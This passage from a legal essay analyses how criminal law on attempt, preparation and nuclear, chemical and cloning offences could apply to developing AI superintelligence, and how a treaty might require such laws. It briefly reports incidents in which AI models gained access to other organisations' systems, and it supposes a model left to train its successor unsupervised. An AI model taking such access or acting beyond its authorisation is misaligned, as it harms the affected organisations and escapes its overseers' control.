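A developer's claim to have been surprised becomes less convincing with each incident. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models gained access to other organisations' systems. A developer who has read about these cases and gives a capable model unsupervised access to thousands of chips will find it hard to deny that he was aware of the risk. A jury could then find him reckless, although knowing that agents may misbehave does not necessarily mean knowing that they may build a superintelligence.

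A developer also has to act once he discovers an unauthorised training run. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man living in an empty house fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had accidentally created the danger and then did nothing about it. A developer who lets the run continue could similarly be guilty of the full offence if it produces a superintelligence. English prosecutors probably couldn't charge him with an attempt before then, because the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires "an act". The Model Penal Code expressly covers omissions, so an American prosecutor might be able to, provided the developer now wanted the run to succeed.

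### The last human act

The last-act test from the baker's case is usually the most favourable to defendants, but it may not be for an autonomous project. Once someone starts a model that needs no more help, the last human act in the crime is done, even if months of experiments and the training run itself are still to come.

John Stonehouse, a British MP and former minister, was in a similar position when he faked his drowning in Miami in 1974. He had insured his life for the benefit of his wife, who knew nothing about the plan. The police found him in Australia before she had claimed any money. In *DPP v Stonehouse* (1977), the House of Lords upheld his conviction for attempting to obtain the insurance money by deception. He had done everything he needed to do, and other people would do the rest, as he expected, because they believed he was dead.

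In a 1997 German case from Passau, Bavaria, a pharmacist whose house had been burgled left a bottle of poisoned schnapps there for the thieves, whom he expected to return. He warned the police officers who were waiting in the house, and no one drank it. The Federal Court of Justice held that he had not yet attempted murder. Under its ruling, someone who sets a trap and is certain that the victim will come begins the attempt by setting it. If the victim's arrival is only a possibility, the attempt begins when the victim comes within reach of the danger.

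A German court could apply this distinction to stage 5. If the directors are sure the model will build a superintelligence, the attempt might begin when they start the model. If they only hope it will, the attempt might not begin until the model has a workable design and starts the final run. No person would act at that moment, so prosecutors would need the model's logs to establish when the attempt began.

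If staff must still replace failed chips, approve a larger budget every week or choose between the model's proposals, the last human act has not happened yet. Laboratories seem to be in this position now, since Anthropic supervises Claude's research and OpenAI's staff often have to intervene. A laboratory that removes its staff from the process would therefore reach the last act sooner than one that keeps them involved, which is sensible because staff who remain involved can still change their minds.

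However, the test would be easy to manipulate. A laboratory could let the model do everything but require a director to press a button before the last hour of training. Nobody would have done the last act until then, even though the laboratory had in substance made the decision months before. Other attempt tests avoid this problem because they depend on how far the whole project has gone. A legislature could also avoid it by making it an offence to start an AI system building a more capable successor without a licence. Orlando Advocate quotes Casar as saying that his bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which is close to that idea. But an offence of starting the process would give investigators a date, a command and usually the name of the person who typed it.

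## Statutes that punish preparation in its own right

An offence of setting an AI system to work on developing its successor without a licence would be a preparatory offence, complete before any superintelligence existed. Legislatures often create such offences when attempt liability would begin too late.

Preparatory offences differ mainly in how much prosecutors must prove about the defendant's aim. Intent offences cover almost any act if the person did it in order to commit a certain kind of crime. Listed-means offences cover possessing or supplying particular things, such as chemicals or hacking software, and usually require some knowledge of their likely use. Prohibited-step offences ban an intermediate step whatever the person's reason for taking it.

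### Any act done with a criminal aim

The UK has one of the broadest intent offences. Under section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, is guilty if he engages in "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

According to the government's explanatory notes, the *Terrorism Act 2006* made preparing terrorist acts an offence because attempt and conspiracy both required a specific planned crime. A man who collected materials alone, without having chosen a target, might have committed neither. Lowe points out in *Preparation of Terrorist Acts Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006* that police can now consider arresting a suspect while he is still preparing.

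Because "any conduct" can be as ordinary as buying a plane ticket, a conviction depends almost entirely on proof of intent. English judges have dealt with the offence's breadth partly through sentencing. In *R v Kahar* (2016), the Court of Appeal ranked section 5 offences in six levels of seriousness. A formal guideline later replaced this ranking.

Section 89a of the German Criminal Code, enacted in 2009, made it a crime to prepare a serious act of violence endangering the state, with a sentence of six months to ten years. The offence, which German judges later narrowed, required both intent and an act from a closed list that included weapons training and obtaining essential parts for a bomb.

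The leading case is *Strafbarkeit wegen Vorbereitung einer schweren staatsgefährdenden Gewalttat* (2014), decided by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH). The defendant had rented a room in a Frankfurt learning centre and followed bomb-making instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine. He scraped the heads off 7,000 to 8,000 matches, kept explosive powder in a pickle jar and took apart two alarm clocks to make timers. In February 2011 he was grinding up fireworks in a kitchen blender when they exploded, burning him and lifting the ceiling by six centimetres. By then he had every part he needed. A trial court sentenced him to three years in prison.

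The BGH quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial. It accepted that a legislature may punish preparation, but considered section 89a at the limit of what the constitution allows, because some of the listed acts are harmless in themselves. To keep the section within that limit, the court held that the defendant must have been "firmly resolved" to carry out the attack when he prepared for it, though he need not have chosen a time or place. The trial court had found only that he accepted the possibility of using the bomb in public, which was not enough.

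Directors of an AI laboratory who plan to finish stage 3, test the model and then decide whether to continue are not firmly resolved to build a superintelligence, however much they like the idea. It would be harder to acquit directors who have already decided to continue unless the tests reveal a danger, because only the test results could change their plan.

The German government later tried to write the court's rule into the statute. Its draft (Bundestag *Drucksache 21/3191*) required a person preparing his own crime to be "firmly resolved", but required a person preparing someone else's only to know or intend that he was making an effective contribution. The government reasoned that a helper usually has no control over what the other person does next. This is a good argument for punishing a laboratory that sells a model's weights, since the laboratory can't get them back, but a much weaker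 one for punishing a cloud provider, which can cut off its customer at any time.

A parliamentary committee replaced "firmly resolved" with "acts with the intention", according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). The new version was published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2017/541 zur Terrorismusbekämpfung*, 2026) and took effect in April 2026. German courts will probably still require a firm resolve, because the BGH derived that rule from the constitution, which an ordinary statute can't change.

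The reform also added two preparatory acts: research to develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and obtaining dangerous tools, such as knives and vehicles, for use in an attack. According to a written statement published by the Bundestag, courts would need stricter proof of resolve once the law covered everyday objects, and prosecutors would struggle to provide it. AI companies buy chips routinely, so a similar offence of obtaining chips to develop superintelligence would be hard to prove for the same reason.

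German courts convicted about six people a year under section 89a between 2017 and 2021, according to the government's draft. The draft also lists one conviction for the separate offence of financing terrorism in 2021, and none in the previous four years. These figures suggest that prosecutors use such offences sparingly. They don't show how many attacks the offences prevented, or how many suspects prosecutors charged with something else.

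A French law of 2014 created the offence of an "individual terrorist undertaking", with a maximum of ten years in prison and a fine of €150,000. The person must prepare certain violent crimes both by dealing with dangerous objects or substances and by committing another listed act, such as watching a possible target or training with weapons. In *Decision no. 2017-625 QPC of 7 April 2017*, the Constitutional Council, France's highest constitutional court, upheld most of the offence but struck out the words "searching for", which had covered people who were only looking for dangerous objects. The court reasoned that looking for something does not in itself show a will to prepare a crime.

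The Council added that prosecutors cannot prove the defendant's intention from the preparatory acts alone. They need other evidence, which the acts must corroborate. Under a French-style AI offence, a prosecutor could not prove intention by arguing that nobody would pay for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run unless they wanted a superintelligence. The prosecutor would need emails or plans, and even then the run would corroborate very little.

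### Listed tools and materials

When Mazzella ordered his chemicals in the 1980s, American prosecutors had to prove that he had attempted to make methamphetamine. Section 841(c) of title 21 of the U.S. Code now makes it a crime to possess a listed chemical with intent to make an illegal drug. The section also covers possessing or distributing a listed chemical while knowing, or having "reasonable cause to believe", that someone will use it for that purpose. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison for the most strictly controlled chemicals, which include the decongestant pseudoephedrine.

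Federal courts disagree about how much a seller has to suspect. The Tenth Circuit held in *United States v. Saffo* (2000) that "reasonable cause to believe" depends on what the particular defendant understood and requires something close to actual knowledge. In *United States v. Kaur* (2004), the Ninth Circuit allowed jurors to ask what a reasonable person who knew the same facts would have concluded. The Ninth Circuit's reading is riskier for a chip seller who has read a laboratory's plans and dismissed them as marketing.

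Explosives law can go further and require the defendant to justify his conduct. Under section 4 of Britain's Explosive Substances Act 1883, a person who makes or knowingly possesses an explosive in suspicious circumstances is guilty unless he shows that he had a lawful object. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. In *R v Copeland* (2020), the case of a young man who had made small amounts of a high explosive at home, the UK Supreme Court held by a majority that private experiments and self-education can be a lawful object. Under a similar rule, an AI laboratory would have to explain what its equipment was for, but it could presumably say that it was for research.

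Computer tools are a closer comparison, because the same program can test a network's defences or break through them. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make, supply or obtain an "article", including a program, intending that someone will use it to commit a hacking offence. A supplier can also be guilty if he only believes such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Adam Mudd, who as a teenager wrote and sold a program for knocking websites offline, pleaded guilty to this and other offences and eventually received a 21-month sentence. His customers had already carried out more than a million attacks, so the case is poor evidence that the offence prevents them.

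Germany has a similar law against hacking programs, section 202c of its criminal code. In 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court read it as covering only programs designed or adapted for crime, not those that could merely be useful to a criminal. Under that approach, a law against "tools for building superintelligence" might cover software written to let a model train its successor unsupervised, but not ordinary chips or training code.

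A court can also require a definite plan, even when the preparation involves dangerous materials. The BGH (2021) held that Germany's offence of preparing an explosives crime applies only if the defendant already has a reasonably concrete idea of the target and time. If a court required the same for AI development, it could rarely convict developers at stage 3, because they don't know when, or whether, a superintelligence will result.

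### Steps that are illegal for any purpose

In the UK, it is a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman, punishable by up to ten years in prison under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 as amended. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the doctor wanted a cloned baby to be born or that a pregnancy followed, and wanting to help an infertile couple is no defence.

The UK Parliament deliberately criminalised a late step in cloning. Scientists can still create cloned embryos for research under licence, and the UK regulator granted a licence to a team in Newcastle in 2004. Germany's Embryo Protection Act also criminalises the earlier step of creating the cloned embryo, with a maximum sentence of five years. France punishes a procedure intended to produce the birth of a cloned child with 30 years in prison, so its law is more like an intent offence.

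Britain's 1990 Act originally defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve, so in November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. Within three weeks, Parliament passed an emergency ban on implanting them. In 2003 the House of Lords decided, in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos all along, because Parliament had meant to regulate embryos however they were made.

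Legislators writing AI laws could easily repeat the mistake. A ban on large "training runs" might miss a laboratory that improves a model by merging it with others or by giving it much more computing power when it answers questions. Judges might extend the ban to these methods, as the Lords did with cloning. But they would hesitate more in a criminal trial than in Quintavalle's case, which was about what a regulator could license.

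The comparison with cloning has a more serious limit. Almost the only reason to implant a cloned embryo is to produce a cloned baby, so a ban on implantation affects almost no innocent projects, but people have many reasons to train a large model. In this respect, implantation is more like the start of stage 5, when the laboratory sets a model to build its successor, than the precursor run in stage 3.

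### Three offences for a precursor run

A legislature that still wanted to stop the project at stage 3 could use any of these techniques. Three simple drafts are:

- **Intent:** A person who intends to create a superintelligent system, or to help someone else create one, commits an offence by doing anything to prepare a training run for that purpose.
- **Listed means:** A person commits an offence by possessing or supplying a computing cluster able to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, if he knows or has reasonable cause to believe that someone will use it in creating a superintelligent system.
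- **Prohibited step:** A person commits an offence by carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP without a licence, if he knows how large the run is or is reckless about its size.

Suppose two laboratories each buy 100,000 H100 chips and carry out identical runs of 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence, one to develop a superintelligence and the other to develop a better coding tool.

| Draft offence | Laboratory that wants superintelligence | Laboratory that wants a coding tool |
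|---|---|---|
| Intent | Guilty as early as stage 1 | Not guilty |
| Listed means | Guilty when it receives enough chips in stage 2 | Probably not guilty |
| Prohibited step | Guilty about three days into the run | Guilty about three days into the run |

The intent offence separates the laboratories correctly, but only if prosecutors can find out what the directors intend. Directors who talk openly about superintelligence would be the easiest to convict, and others would learn to describe the same project as a coding tool. The offence also starts very early, because a small scaling experiment in stage 1 would be enough if its purpose was to plan the large run.

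The listed-means offence covers any cluster larger than about 32,000 H100s. It would let police act before training starts, and it would apply to a chip supplier who knows the buyer's purpose but doesn't share it. The coding laboratory should avoid liability if its managers expect to sell an ordinary product. Their risk would be greater if they also planned to use the tool in their own AI research. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a jury could ask whether a reasonable person who knew about that plan would have expected it to lead to a superintelligence.

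Under the prohibited-step offence, the prosecution needs no evidence of either laboratory's ultimate aim. It can rely on chip logs, electricity records and proof that the managers knew roughly how large the run was. The laboratory that wants superintelligence can't escape liability by claiming to want a coding tool, but the laboratory that really does want a coding tool has no defence either. The Sanders-Casar bill's pause on large-scale training has the same effect.

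If the aim is to prevent a dangerous model from existing, convicting both makes sense, because a model's abilities don't depend on why someone trained it. Giving both sets of managers 20 years in prison makes less sense. A sensible statute would set a modest maximum penalty for an unlicensed run and a much higher one if prosecutors also proved intent to create a superintelligence. The coding laboratory could avoid any penalty by getting a licence, provided the regulator was issuing them.

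A numerical compute threshold is clear, wherever a legislature sets it. As the BGH noted in the Frankfurt case, German constitutional law requires more precise definitions for crimes with heavier sentences. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP should meet that standard more easily than a ban on systems that "could lead to" superintelligence. But it would not cover a laboratory that found a way to build superintelligence with less compute.

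Making preparation a complete crime can also push liability back further than the legislature intended, because people can attempt or conspire to commit the new crime. If the prohibited-step offence were indictable in England, directors could be guilty of attempting it as soon as they started a run they meant to take past the limit. In the United States, if Congress included attempts, installing the chips for a definite illegal run might be a substantial step. The BGH had a similar concern about obtaining bomb parts, which it described as preparation for another preparatory offence. Germany's new law punishes attempts at most of the listed acts, but not attempts to obtain or store essential parts.

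Treating preparation as a complete offence also removes the usual legal incentive to stop. Once the run has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, the directors can't rely on renunciation, even if they shut the run down and report themselves the same day. Section 89a of the German code lets a court reduce the sentence, or impose none, in certain cases where the offender abandons his preparations and averts the danger. An AI statute should have a similar provision, especially for staff who discover partway through a run that it is larger than they thought.

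## Laws against taking part in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons development

Sanders and Casar defend their bill's 20-year maximum sentence by comparing it to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Weapons laws are a natural model for the bill because they are among the few criminal laws that use the word "develop". Several cover anyone who takes part in a project, no matter how far it is from a working weapon.

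### What the offences cover

Section 2122 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon outside the government's programme. Congress added those words in December 2004. Before then, the section covered acts such as making, possessing and transferring a weapon.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that the participant wanted the weapon, or that anyone came close to building it. If a superintelligence ban copied this wording, it would cover a junior engineer who maintains the data-loading code, as long as she knew what the directors were building. She might escape a conspiracy charge if she didn't share their aim, but knowledge is enough for a participation charge. The section sets no minimum contribution, so a court would have to decide whether an electrician who wires the data centre is a participant.

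In Britain, a person can commit the offence in section 47 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* even earlier. A person takes part in developing a nuclear weapon if he does anything that helps someone else develop "the capability to produce" one, and he knows or has reason to believe that it will have that effect. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Under an AI version, the chip maker's sales director could be guilty even if she had dismissed the laboratory's prospectus as marketing, because jurors might decide that it gave her reason to believe she was helping the laboratory develop the capability to produce superintelligence. But her act must actually help someone, so if the police had invented the laboratory, prosecutors would have to charge her with an attempt and prove intent.

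Germany tightened its rules in 1990, after a scandal over a German company that had helped Libya build a chemical weapons factory. Under section 19 of the *War Weapons Control Act* (in the interior ministry's unofficial translation), anyone who develops nuclear weapons, or induces or encourages someone else to do so, faces one to five years in prison. Negligent development is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years. An AI version of this law would therefore cover a developer who never considered that his model might build a superintelligence but should have.

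Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* contains the offence that best fits stage 2. The Act makes it a crime, punishable by life imprisonment, to construct premises or install equipment intending them to be used to produce chemical weapons. An AI version would apply when the laboratory started building a data centre for the final run. A landowner who allowed the construction would be guilty only if he also intended that use.

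Biological weapons laws cover organisms that scientists also need for medicine. Under section 175(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person can go to prison for up to ten years for knowingly possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person wanted a weapon. A similar AI offence would mainly affect laboratories that have chips but no product that needs them.

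The exceptions in these laws are worth copying too. Under section 49 of the British Act of 2001, a person who discovers that he has a nuclear weapon has a defence if he takes all reasonable steps to tell the government or the police as soon as he reasonably can. The Sanders-Casar bill needs a similar defence for a laboratory that finds a precursor trait when testing a finished model. The German Act exempts work that is suitable and intended for protection against the effects of nuclear weapons, and a drafter could adapt this exemption to cover research on controlling dangerous models.

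### Whether 20 years matches the nuclear penalties

The table compares the penalties and shows how early each offence would apply to the example project if a legislature rewrote it for superintelligence.

| Offence | Required state of mind | Prison sentence | Earliest stage under an AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: taking part in developing an atomic weapon (42 U.S.C. 2122) | Knowledge | 25 years to life | 1, if the research is for the project |
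| US: taking part in or supporting a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme (18 U.S.C. 832(a)) | Wilfulness, or knowledge for support | Up to 20 years | None, unless such a power runs the project |
| US: having or using a nuclear production facility without a licence (42 U.S.C. 2131) | Wilfulness | Up to 10 years, or life if the aim is to injure the US or help a foreign state | 2, once the chips are installed |
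| UK: helping to develop a nuclear weapon (section 47) | Knowledge or reason to believe | Up to life | 1, if the research helps the project |
| Germany: developing or encouraging nuclear weapons (section 19) | Intent or negligence | Usually 1 to 5 years; up to 2 for negligence | 1, if the research is for the project |
| UK: building premises for chemical weapons (section 11) | Intent | Up to life | 2 |

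The 20-year figure comes closest to section 832(a), in the U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022), which covers weapons programmes run by designated terrorist organisations or by states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. Most offences involving nuclear material, such as moving plutonium across a border without authority, have the same maximum sentence. So do some other breaches of the Atomic Energy Act if the offender means to injure the United States or help a foreign state.

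But the main offence of developing an atomic weapon carries a much heavier penalty. Section 2272(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires at least 25 years in prison for anyone who violates section 2122, or attempts or conspires to. An engineer who knowingly helped a private company work on an atomic bomb would therefore get at least five years more than the bill's maximum for building a superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* described the bill's penalties as "on par with the illegal development of nuclear weapons", which is wrong for that offence. The sponsors' phrase, "similar to existing penalties related to" such development, is vague enough to be defensible.

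The heavier penalty dates from 2004. Before then, the ordinary maximum for making an atomic weapon was ten years in prison, though an offender who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign state could be sentenced to life.

Congress would be unwise to raise the bill's penalty to match. A 25-year minimum leaves a judge no way to distinguish the director who starts the final run from the engineer who maintains the data-loading code. The licensing offence in section 2131 is a better model. It covers production facilities, which make or separate fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Operating one without a licence is a serious crime in itself, and the maximum sentence rises steeply if the operator has a hostile aim. A ban could grade unlicensed precursor runs in the same way.

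### The Los Alamos physicist

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni worked until 1988 at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Twenty years later he told an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official that he could help Venezuela build a bomb within ten years. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos Charged with Transmitting Classified Nuclear Weapons Data* (2010), he then delivered a coded 132-page plan, which his wife had edited, and set his fee at $793,000. The agent paid him $20,000 in cash. Nobody accused the Venezuelan government of wrongdoing, and the plan could not have produced a weapon because it went to the FBI.

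Prosecutors charged the couple with conspiring and attempting to participate in the development of an atomic weapon. They could bring those charges even though the project was impossible and the agent was only pretending, because the couple could conspire with each other. Mascheroni pleaded guilty to communicating secret nuclear data and other offences, but not to the charges about developing a weapon. His plea agreement provided for 24 to 66 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plead Guilty*. In January 2015 a judge sentenced him to 60 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison* (2015). That is a fifth of the minimum sentence for participation. His wife received a year and a day.

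Prosecutors may have doubted that advice to an imaginary programme counts as attempted participation. They may also have wanted to avoid a trial about secret weapons data, or used the threat of a 25-year minimum sentence to get a plea. No court decided what "participate in the development of" means.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium-enrichment programme, ran a network that sold enrichment equipment to Libya and other states. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 without having built a bomb. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. Several of his suppliers were less fortunate:

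- Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, helped to arrange equipment for Libya's planned enrichment plant. His first trial collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over evidence. In 2008 a court in Stuttgart sentenced him to five and a half years after he confessed as part of a deal.
- Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, engineers in South Africa, worked on a piping system for the same plant. They pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences of 18 and 13 years.
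- Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco accepted convictions in 2012 under Switzerland's law on war material. The sons received 50 and 41 months but had already spent about that long in custody. Their father's sentence was suspended. The Swiss government had destroyed many of the files, which included weapon designs.

These are the best examples of courts punishing early work on a weapon that never existed. The piping system was several steps from a bomb, much as stage 2 is several steps from a superintelligence. But the buyer was a government with a secret weapons programme, and the suppliers had little innocent reason to hide what the equipment was for. By contrast, most companies that sell chips to an AI laboratory do so openly.

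### Ebisawa and Crawford

In 2021, Takeshi Ebisawa tried to sell nuclear material from Myanmar. American prosecutors describe him as a leader of the yakuza, Japan's organised crime groups. KEYT reports that he thought the buyer was an Iranian general who wanted the material for a weapons programme, but the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had invented the general. A laboratory found weapons-grade plutonium in Ebisawa's samples. According to the DEA's *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* (2026), he received a combined 20-year sentence in March 2026 for nuclear trafficking, drug, weapons and money-laundering offences.

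Ebisawa's sentence is weak support for the sponsors' comparison because it covered six counts, and section 831 limits the prison term for most nuclear-material conspiracies to ten years. Prosecutors also treated him as a trafficker, so they didn't have to prove that anyone was developing a weapon.

Glendon Crawford's case is closer to AI development in one respect, because he was designing his own weapon instead of copying a known one. Crawford, an industrial mechanic in New York state, planned to mount a powerful X-ray machine on a truck and kill Muslims with radiation. Undercover agents supplied a machine they had disabled. A jury convicted him in 2015, partly for attempting to produce a radiological weapon, and a judge sentenced him to 30 years. Most AI laboratories would be harder to convict, because Crawford had a definite device in mind and wanted it only to kill people.

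Prosecutions like these are very rare, and nearly all of the defendants pleaded guilty. Appeal courts have therefore had little chance to decide how small a contribution counts as participation, or how sure a supplier must be about the buyer's plans. We can't tell from the rarity of prosecutions whether the laws deter people, because few people know how to build a nuclear weapon, and intelligence agencies may prefer recruiting or sabotaging a supplier to having him put on trial.

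### How states disagree about "manufacture"

Governments have argued since the 1960s about when work on a nuclear weapon becomes illegal under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promise in article II not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. During the negotiations, Alva Myrdal of Sweden compared the path to a bomb to a ladder with many rungs, and asked at which rung the treaty should stop a state.

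William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a Senate committee in July 1968 how the United States interpreted "manufacture". He declined to define the term fully but said that evidence of a purpose to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would producing components relevant only to a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not, if international inspectors could monitor these activities.

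The Foster criteria resemble the American law of attempt, since both rely on evidence of purpose and on materials with no lawful use. In the example project, the criteria would not cover stage 3 if the laboratory had a commercial reason for the run and let a regulator inspect it. They would cover code that was useful only for building a superintelligence.

Foster spoke for one government, and some lawyers read the treaty more narrowly. Daniel Joyner, in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011), argued that manufacture means physically making a weapon or its components. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and learning certain skills. That work is evidence of a violation under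 Foster's approach but may be lawful preparation under Joyner's.

A drafter can avoid part of this dispute by choosing a broader verb, such as "develop". The treaties on biological and chemical weapons prohibit states from developing these weapons as well as producing them, so research aimed at a weapon is harder to defend. It is still uncertain exactly when development begins, but it clearly begins before there is anything to assemble.

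### Why the test ban covers only explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, takes the opposite approach by prohibiting nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. Some delegations proposed banning preparations too. But preparations are harder to detect than explosions, since a test tunnel can look like a mine, while seismometers can detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away. The nuclear-armed states also wanted to maintain their weapons and, in some cases, to be able to resume testing.

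Supporters of a narrow AI law could cite the test ban as a precedent for prohibiting only the finished act, since preparations for superintelligence, like those for a nuclear test, are hard to tell from ordinary work. However, other states have time to respond to a single illegal test, while people who want to ban superintelligence doubt that there would be any time to respond to the first superintelligence. If they are right, the test ban is a poor model, however easy it is to verify.

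### How strong the nuclear analogy is

Plutonium is rare, and a laboratory can identify it from a tiny sample. Inspectors treat about 8 kilograms as potentially enough for a bomb. But nobody can tell by looking at a model's weights whether the next training run will produce a superintelligence. An expert can also testify that a part belongs in a bomb, because bombs have a known design. Superintelligence has no known design, and a company may start a precursor training run for purely commercial reasons.

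Defenders of the analogy reply that nuclear technology has civilian uses too. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use fuel with about 4%, while weapons usually need around 90%. Most of the work of separating isotopes comes early, so a plant that produces 4% fuel has already done about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. Its operator, like the laboratory at the end of stage 3, has a valuable commercial product and has already done most of the work needed to make a forbidden one.

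They add that a large computing cluster is almost as hard to hide as an enrichment plant. Excluding cooling, the 100,000 chips in stage 3 would draw about 70 megawatts, enough to power more than 50,000 American homes. Very few companies can design or make such chips, and the buildings that house them are visible from space.

This is a good reply about the hardware, but it supports licensing better than it supports a ban on precursors. Governments don't generally treat the operator of an enrichment plant as a weapons developer because the plant's fuel is two-thirds of the way to a bomb. They license the plant, measure the uranium and inspect the records. The bill's pause on large training runs, followed by charters, is similar. But its permanent ban on precursor systems is stricter than American law on enrichment, so the sponsors can't justify it by the nuclear comparison alone.

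Inspection would also be less reliable for AI. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but tests of a model may miss an ability that appears only with further training. An inventory check can show that plutonium is missing, but it would not show that someone had copied a model's weights, because the originals would still be in place. The thief could then continue training the copy elsewhere.

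The difference in timing may matter most. Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb was possible. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls suggested that a bomb might need about 1 kilogram of uranium-235, but the one dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. A law passed in 1940 against taking part in atomic weapons development could still have covered people who knew their project aimed to build a bomb. It would have been much less useful against a chemist purifying uranium for a reactor, and most people working on stage 3 are in the chemist's position.

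## Treaty duties to criminalize and jurisdiction across borders

A laboratory facing a national ban could move its training run to a country without one, so supporters of a ban want a treaty. To hold individual engineers and directors liable, the treaty would need to require every member state to pass its own criminal law.

### Four duties to pass a law

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) is the clearest model. Each member must enact "penal legislation" prohibiting people and companies on its territory from doing anything that the convention forbids states to do. It must also apply that legislation to its own nationals anywhere. Under Article I, the forbidden activities include developing chemical weapons and helping or encouraging anyone else to do so.

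Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) requires states to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons, but leaves each state to decide whether that means criminal penalties. Article 5 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) mentions penal sanctions, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology. The Council used its power to bind all UN members, so no state could avoid the duty by refusing to sign. The resolution covers only non-state actors, meaning people and organisations not acting under a state's lawful authority.

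| Instrument | Criminal penalties | Attempt | Assistance | Financing | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Articles I and VII | Required | Not named | Named | Not named | Only military preparations to use the weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Articles III and IV | Left to each state | Not named | Named, but only for states | Not named | Not named |
| Nuclear prohibition treaty, Articles 1 and 5 | Required | Not named | Named | Not named | Not named |
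| Resolution 1540, paragraph 2 | "Effective laws" required | Named | Named | Named | Not named |

An AI treaty that copied Resolution 1540's list would cover an investor who financed the project. But it would leave each state to apply its own test for when an attempt begins, so the same directors might be guilty of attempt at stage 4 in one country and not until stage 5 in another. A treaty could avoid most of this inconsistency by requiring every state to prohibit the precursor run itself.

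### How many states have complied

A Security Council committee monitors how states implement Resolution 1540. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022). In a March 2023 statement published by the United Nations, the committee reported that 185 states had filed a first report on their measures and that the remaining eight had still not done so in the latest reporting period. Only 38 states had submitted a voluntary action plan since 2007.

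These figures count states that have submitted reports, whether or not they have passed the required laws. A state that reports having no law against financing biological weapons still counts among the 185, so more than eight states must lack some of the required laws. An international organisation helps members of the Chemical Weapons Convention draft their laws, but dozens of the 193 members have not passed complete ones.

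Many of the missing laws matter little, because a country with no chemical industry is an unlikely place to make nerve gas. A missing AI law would also matter little at first in a country with no large data centres. But a company can build a data centre in a year or two, and a country with cheap electricity and no ban would attract anyone trying to avoid the treaty. An AI treaty would therefore need nearly all the states that could host a large cluster to comply, and a way to stop chips from reaching the others.

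### Genocide and the Rome Statute

International law already punishes individuals for the early stages of a few crimes. Article III of the Genocide Convention (1948) makes conspiracy, attempt, and direct and public incitement punishable alongside genocide itself. A court could in theory convict planners of conspiracy to commit genocide before anyone died, but the international tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia convicted people of it only after massacres had taken place.

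The Rome Statute (1998), which created the International Criminal Court, covers attempt but not conspiracy. Article 25(3)(f) applies to a person who starts to carry out a crime "by means of a substantial step" but fails because of circumstances independent of his intentions. The wording combines the Model Penal Code's test with the French idea that an attempt begins when the person starts to execute the crime. Someone who "completely and voluntarily" gives up the criminal purpose is not liable for the attempt. The court has applied the provision to attacks that some of the intended victims survived. In 2021, for example, it convicted Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, of attempted murder among many other crimes. These cases give little guidance on whether work on a project years from completion counts as an attempt.

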